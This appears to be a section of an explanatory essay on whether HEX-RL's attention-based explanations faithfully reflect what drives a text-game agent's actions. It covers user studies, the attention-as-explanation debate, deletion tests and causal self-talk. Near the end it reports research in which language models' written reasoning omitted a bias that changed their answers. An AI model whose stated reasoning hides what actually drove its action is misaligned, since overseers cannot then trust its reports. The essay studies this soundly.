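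The study did not test HEX-RL. Of the four methods, the highlighted picture is the closest to HEX-RL's immediate explanations, since both pick out parts of the input that influenced a single action. Its poor result doesn't transfer directly to HEX-RL, because sentences about a text game may be easier to interpret than highlights on a screen, and HEX-RL's immediate explanations are not meant to reveal a long-term goal. The study is relevant to HEX-RL because it found that people can report understanding an explanation and still be unable to use it, and Peng and colleagues measured only such reports.

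### The case for asking people's opinions

Ratings still measure things that matter to users. People may ignore an explanation that is tedious or hard to read, even if it would have helped them. Comments in the snippet study showed that HEX-RL's sentences sound robotic, which an accuracy test would not have shown. In the Ms. Pacman study, the low ratings for the reward forecast point to a problem that its designers could fix, which is that people need some knowledge of how agents learn from rewards to understand it.

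Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend collecting opinions as well as measuring performance, and checking whether the two match. When they don't, an explanation may give people strong false beliefs.

Performance is also an imperfect measure of understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify graphs of data over time. The explanations highlighted the part of each graph that the AI supposedly relied on, and were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Some participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. Participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated with their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. In practice, as Baer and colleagues point out, users can't verify how correct an explanation is, so they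 can't tell whether their sense of understanding is reliable.

Researchers still use both kinds of measure. *ReShap* (2026) has people infer an agent's action and rate how much they trust it. *CausalXRL* (2026) assesses explainability by how strongly people agree that the explanations are satisfying, sufficient and helpful for understanding, much as Peng and colleagues did.

### A later test from the same research group

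Riedl, who co-wrote HEX-RL, later worked on *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022), which included a prediction test. The researchers trained extra models alongside an agent to track how each source of reward or punishment influences it. The system uses these models to compare the agent's path with the one the user expected. For example, it may explain that the lower path passes near dangerous blue obstacles and that "going up feels safer".

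The 81 participants watched an agent on a small grid and predicted whether it would go up or down to reach a green square. Some coloured shapes on the grid were dangerous, but participants didn't know which. The researchers set up the first round so that everyone would guess wrong. After each round, participants saw the right answer, and all but one group also saw an explanation. The researchers used the next two predictions to measure what participants had learned.

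| Explanation | Second round correct | Third round correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Average expected reward of each path | 81% | 81% | 67% |
| Heatmap of expected rewards | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| None | 75% | 70% | 55% |

The group without explanations did much better than the 25% expected from guessing for both rounds, which shows why such a group is necessary. Experiential explanations were significantly better than no explanation, but not significantly better than the other two types. The percentages imply groups of 19 to 21 people, so the lead over the next-best type is 18 people against 14. According to the abstract, however, people predicted better with experiential explanations than with "other standard types of explanation".

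Alabdulkarim and colleagues also collected ratings, and participants' opinions mostly agreed with their performance. Experiential explanations had the highest average rating on every scale except trust. Among participants whose comments described the explanations as useful, 89% got both predictions right. However, participants gave their final ratings after learning whether their predictions were right, so success may have made the explanations seem more useful.

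This test goes further than the HEX-RL studies because participants had to apply what they had learned to a new situation. But it was easy, since there were only two possible answers and the explanation nearly named the dangerous shape. A similar test for HEX-RL would need several commands for the same object, because an explanation such as "egg is interactable" doesn't distinguish between them.

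## Whether the explanations show what drove the action

An explanation is plausible if it seems sensible to a person and faithful if it reports what produced the action. The human studies measured plausibility. Peng and colleagues also claim faithfulness when they write that HEX-RL's attention points to the facts "that most influenced the choice of actions".

An explanation can be convincing even if it doesn't give the real reason for the agent's action. Suppose HEX-RL had learned to type "take egg" whenever the room's text began with "Up a Tree", whatever its graph contained. The explanation "egg is interactable" would look sensible, because there is an egg and the player can take it. But the agent would have typed the same command without that fact in its graph, and a reader couldn't tell this from the explanation.

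Some researchers value plausible explanations for their own sake. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) cites an article by Riedl, later a co-author of HEX-RL, that compares such explanations to the stories people tell to justify their past actions. These stories can be valuable even if they don't accurately describe what happened in the brain. But a developer trying to find out why an agent keeps failing needs a faithful explanation.

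### The argument behind the explanations

Peng and colleagues don't spell out why the explanations should be faithful, but their design implies an argument:

- The policy reads the graph when it chooses a command.
- The attention weights measure how much each fact influenced the choice.
- The facts with the highest weights are therefore the reasons for the command.

The policy does read the graph. But HEX-RL draws its explanations only from the attention over the four sub-graphs, and information can reach the command in other ways. For "take egg", there are four routes:

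| Route to the command | What it carries | Source of explanations? |
|---|---|---|
| Room text, through q | The description of a jewelled egg in a nest | No |
| Full graph, through q | Facts about the egg and about earlier rooms | No |
| Sub-graphs, through the β weights | Current facts such as (egg, is, interactable) | Yes |
| Graph mask | Whether "egg" can fill the blank in "take ___" | No |

The β weights only divide attention among the four sub-graphs, so one sub-graph can get a high weight even when all four have little effect on an action's score. For example, if q adds 3 points to the network's score for "take egg" and the sub-graphs together add 0.2, the object attributes could still have a β weight of 0.7, and HEX-RL would give "egg is interactable" as the reason for the action.

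### Whether attention measures influence

Language researchers have argued about this since 2019. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined networks that classify texts or answer questions about them. They ranked the words in a text by how much the output changed when each was removed, then compared this ranking with the ranking by attention. On their measure of agreement, identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score 0. Agreement averaged about 0.3 for film reviews and at most 0.14 for newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball.

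Jain and Wallace also changed the weights directly. In one negative film review, the network gave a high weight to "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time". They found a different set of weights that highlighted "was" and led to practically the same prediction. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that a text can have more than one valid explanation, and that Jain and Wallace changed a finished network's attention weights separately for each text, although the network had learned those weights together with its other parts. They therefore trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights. This worked on several tasks, but the alternative weights were less useful to a simpler network. When it classified film reviews, that network scored 0.70 out of 1 with the alternative weights, 0.91 with the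 original weights and 0.86 with equal weights. The original weights had evidently captured something about which words matter.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention can be a plausible explanation without being a faithful one, and they say their results should make anyone looking for a single faithful interpretation hesitate.

"Attention is not not Explanation" also proposes making all the attention weights equal and checking whether the network gets worse. On one news task, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention there could explain very little. For HEX-RL, this check would mean fixing every β weight at 0.25 and training again. Q*BERT's scores suggest that an agent can play about as well without the part that supplies the explanations.

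### Attention on graphs

HEX-RL computes attention with much the same formula as the networks in Jain and Wallace's main experiments. But those networks read text with a recurrent encoder, so the results apply more directly to HEX-RL's α weights, which cover the text, than to its β weights. Jain and Wallace found much better agreement in simple networks that processed each word separately, probably because a recurrent encoder mixes words together. The vector for "waste", for example, also carries information about the words around it. Graph attention mixes neighbouring nodes in the same way, so a high weight on the egg may be due to something linked to it.

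Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) studied graph attention directly in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*. They weakened one link at a time and recorded how much the network's confidence in its prediction fell. On Cora, a set of research papers linked by citations, a link's average attention weight correlated with this fall at only 0.18.

They then accounted for what later layers do with the information. If a link has a weight of 0.9 in one layer and the next layer multiplies the result by 0.25, that path contributes only 0.225. This correction raised the correlation to 0.85. It helped much less for GATv2, a newer type of graph attention, raising the correlation on Cora from 0.01 to 0.10.

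Attention can therefore be informative about a graph network, but the raw weights are unreliable. HEX-RL adds up each node's weights, and Peng and colleagues describe no correction for later steps. A correction would also have to account for q, which doesn't pass through the β weights.

Even an accurate measure of influence might not explain why the agent chose a particular command. HEX-RL is also trained to predict which commands are valid, so the egg may get a high weight because some valid commands involve it, whether or not the agent takes it.

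### Testing an explanation by deleting a fact

Peng and colleagues report no test in which they remove a fact that HEX-RL named and check whether its choice changes. Such a test would be fairly simple. It would record the probability of "take egg", delete (egg, is, interactable) from the graph and record the probability again. It would then restore the fact, delete a randomly chosen one and compare the two changes. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

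| Graph the agent receives | Probability of "take egg" if the explanation is faithful | Probability if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Without the named fact | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Without a random fact | 0.57 | 0.57 |

In the faithful case, deleting the named fact lowers the probability by 0.35, while deleting the random fact lowers it by 0.03. In the other case, deleting the named fact has no more effect than deleting the random one. Researchers would need to average over hundreds of commands, because a single command would be weak evidence.

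The graph mask complicates the test. Deleting every fact about the egg would stop the agent from using the word "egg", so the probability would collapse regardless of the attention weights. The test should therefore delete only the attribute and leave the egg in the graph.

The other difficulty is that the agent can get the same information from more than one place. The sub-graph and the full graph both contain the attribute, and the room's text describes the egg, so deleting the fact from one of them may have no effect. Researchers could find out which source the agent relies on by deleting the fact from the sub-graph alone, then from both graphs, and then also editing the text.

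A common objection to deletion tests is that a network may behave strangely when its input is unlike anything it was trained on. Shin and colleagues therefore weakened links instead of removing them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses the objection in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that the scores predict the effects of certain changes and that the model was trained on inputs with such changes. Unfamiliar input may be less of a problem for HEX-RL than for most networks, because the model that fills its graph makes so many mistakes that facts are routinely missing.

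Attention-like weights can pass such a test. On one dataset in *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026), removing the neighbour with the highest learned weight lowered the probability of the network's prediction 12.2 times as much as removing a random neighbour. The effect was weaker on another dataset.

### What a readable graph does guarantee

The best defence of HEX-RL is that its explanations can name only facts in its graph, which is real input to the agent. A separate program that explains an opaque agent from outside might mention things the agent had no information about.

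The explanations also expose some errors in the agent's graph. In *Balances*, the statement "I have furniture" was false but matched the graph. A developer who reads it can tell that something went wrong when the language model filled the graph, and can fix the problem without knowing whether the false fact affected the command.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* calls a policy "inherently understandable" if its form makes each decision explainable, as a set of rules does. The survey puts methods that make the agent's information and surroundings readable in a separate category, and HEX-RL is closer to that one.

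### Training an agent to rely on its own reports

In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) at DeepMind tried to build faithfulness into an agent. They distinguish correlational faithfulness, where an agent's behaviour matches its reports, from causal faithfulness, where changing a report changes the behaviour to match. An agent that reports "egg is interactable" whenever it takes the egg could have the correlational kind without the causal kind.

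Their agent explores a 3D world with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contains a duck with a made-up name, such as "dax" or "plork", and the agent earns a reward for reaching the one named in its instructions. The names have a 10% chance of being shuffled between trials, so the agent has to remember where each duck is and notice changes. It also constantly outputs messages reporting where it believes the ducks are.

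Roy and colleagues first fed these messages back to the agent as input. This had almost no effect, because the agent's memory already contained the same information. They then reset the memory at random moments during training while keeping the latest message. After a reset, the agent needed the message to find the right duck quickly. Two other versions simulated the resets on recordings of the agent's behaviour.

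To test causal faithfulness, the researchers inserted a message saying the wanted duck was in a random room, and checked whether the agent went there next. Agents trained only with feedback went there barely more often than chance, while all three versions with resets went there much more often. The results were weaker when the messages were English sentences, and one of the versions that used recordings then had little success.

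In this test, the researchers had to reset the agent's memory whenever they inserted a message, so the results don't show that a message would outweigh what the agent already remembers. The message also had to contain everything relevant to the task, which is feasible for a task involving four ducks but hardly feasible for a game like *Zork*.

The failure of simple feedback suggests that HEX-RL may have a similar problem, because its sub-graphs also repeat information that the agent gets elsewhere. Training gives the agent no particular incentive to use them. One remedy would be to randomly blank out the text and the full graph during training, so that the agent had to choose a command from the sub-graphs alone.

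### Testing explanations as predictions

Another approach is to test whether an explanation predicts what the agent does. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, summarise an agent's recorded behaviour in sentences. One sentence describes an agent controlling a phone mast as tilting the antenna up when interference is below medium, throughput is low and several other conditions hold. Their system turns the sentences into rules and counts how often the rules give the same action the agent took.

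Across four tasks, the rules matched the agent about 75% of the time when they described each quantity only as low or high, and 80% when they used five levels. Terra and colleagues also count the conditions that appear as explanations for more than one action, since these are ambiguous, and "Egg is interactable" would be one of them.

In Roy and colleagues' terms, this test measures correlational faithfulness. A rule about interference could predict the antenna's movements even if the agent responded to something else that rises and falls with interference.

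### The written reasoning of language models

No part of HEX-RL takes its explanations as input, so changing an explanation can't change a command. Language-model agents, by contrast, usually write out their reasoning before they act, and the action depends partly on that text. That reasoning can still be incomplete. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) describes earlier research in which a deliberately introduced bias changed models' answers, but the models never mentioned it in their written reasoning.

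*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested how reasoning affects agents that move files, some of which are locked. With their own reasoning, the agents never moved a locked file. When the researchers replaced it with reasoning written for a situation where the file was unlocked, one model moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases and another in 41 of 104. When they kept the reasoning and changed the history instead, the outcome changed in at most two cases.

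When the researchers then edited only the statements about whether the file was locked, the action changed in just one case. The agents seemed to follow the plan and conclusions in their reasoning, while the stated fact about the lock, which a reader would probably take as the reason for the action, had almost no effect by itself. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simple grid world. Editing the reasoning strongly shifted which actions the agents preferred, but changes in whether their stated beliefs were correct explained only a small part of the changes in their actions.

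Looking inside a model doesn't automatically show what drove its action. Researchers in Anthropic's Fellows Program built CHIVE, a system that tests explanations of a language model's behaviour by editing the prompt. They gave some AI agents tools for reading the model's internal activity and asked them to predict the results of these edits. These agents did no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

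Some researchers now train models to be more faithful. Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, compares the features that drive a model's decision with those its explanation emphasises. The match was largely unrelated to the model's accuracy, and training could improve it without making the model worse at its task. *Why2Speak* (2026) uses a reward that resembles Roy and colleagues' idea:

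reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

"Correct" is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. "Dependence" is 1 if the model would have decided differently with its reasoning cut short, and 0 otherwise. A right decision therefore earns 1.3 if it depended on the full reasoning and 1 if it didn't. The bonus encourages the model to use its reasoning, but it doesn't depend on whether every statement in that reasoning is true.

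### Fixed templates and free text

HEX-RL's templates prevent several of these problems. Each sentence corresponds to one fact in the graph, so a researcher knows which fact to delete to test it. The templates can't add an invented motive or make a weak reason sound better. Free text can do both, and a single paragraph of reasoning may contain dozens of claims that researchers would have to test separately.

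Unlike a language model, however, the templates cannot express a goal, such as getting through the dark cellar, or a comparison between commands.

### Explanation and trust

Ammanabrolu's research group, PEARLS Lab, cites the HEX-RL paper on its website and writes that truly trustworthy agents "need to be able to explain why they are performing the actions", but the statement doesn't include a way to check such an explanation. In the paper, Peng and colleagues advise against relying on systems for more critical applications if they are prone to error, either in a task or in explaining it.
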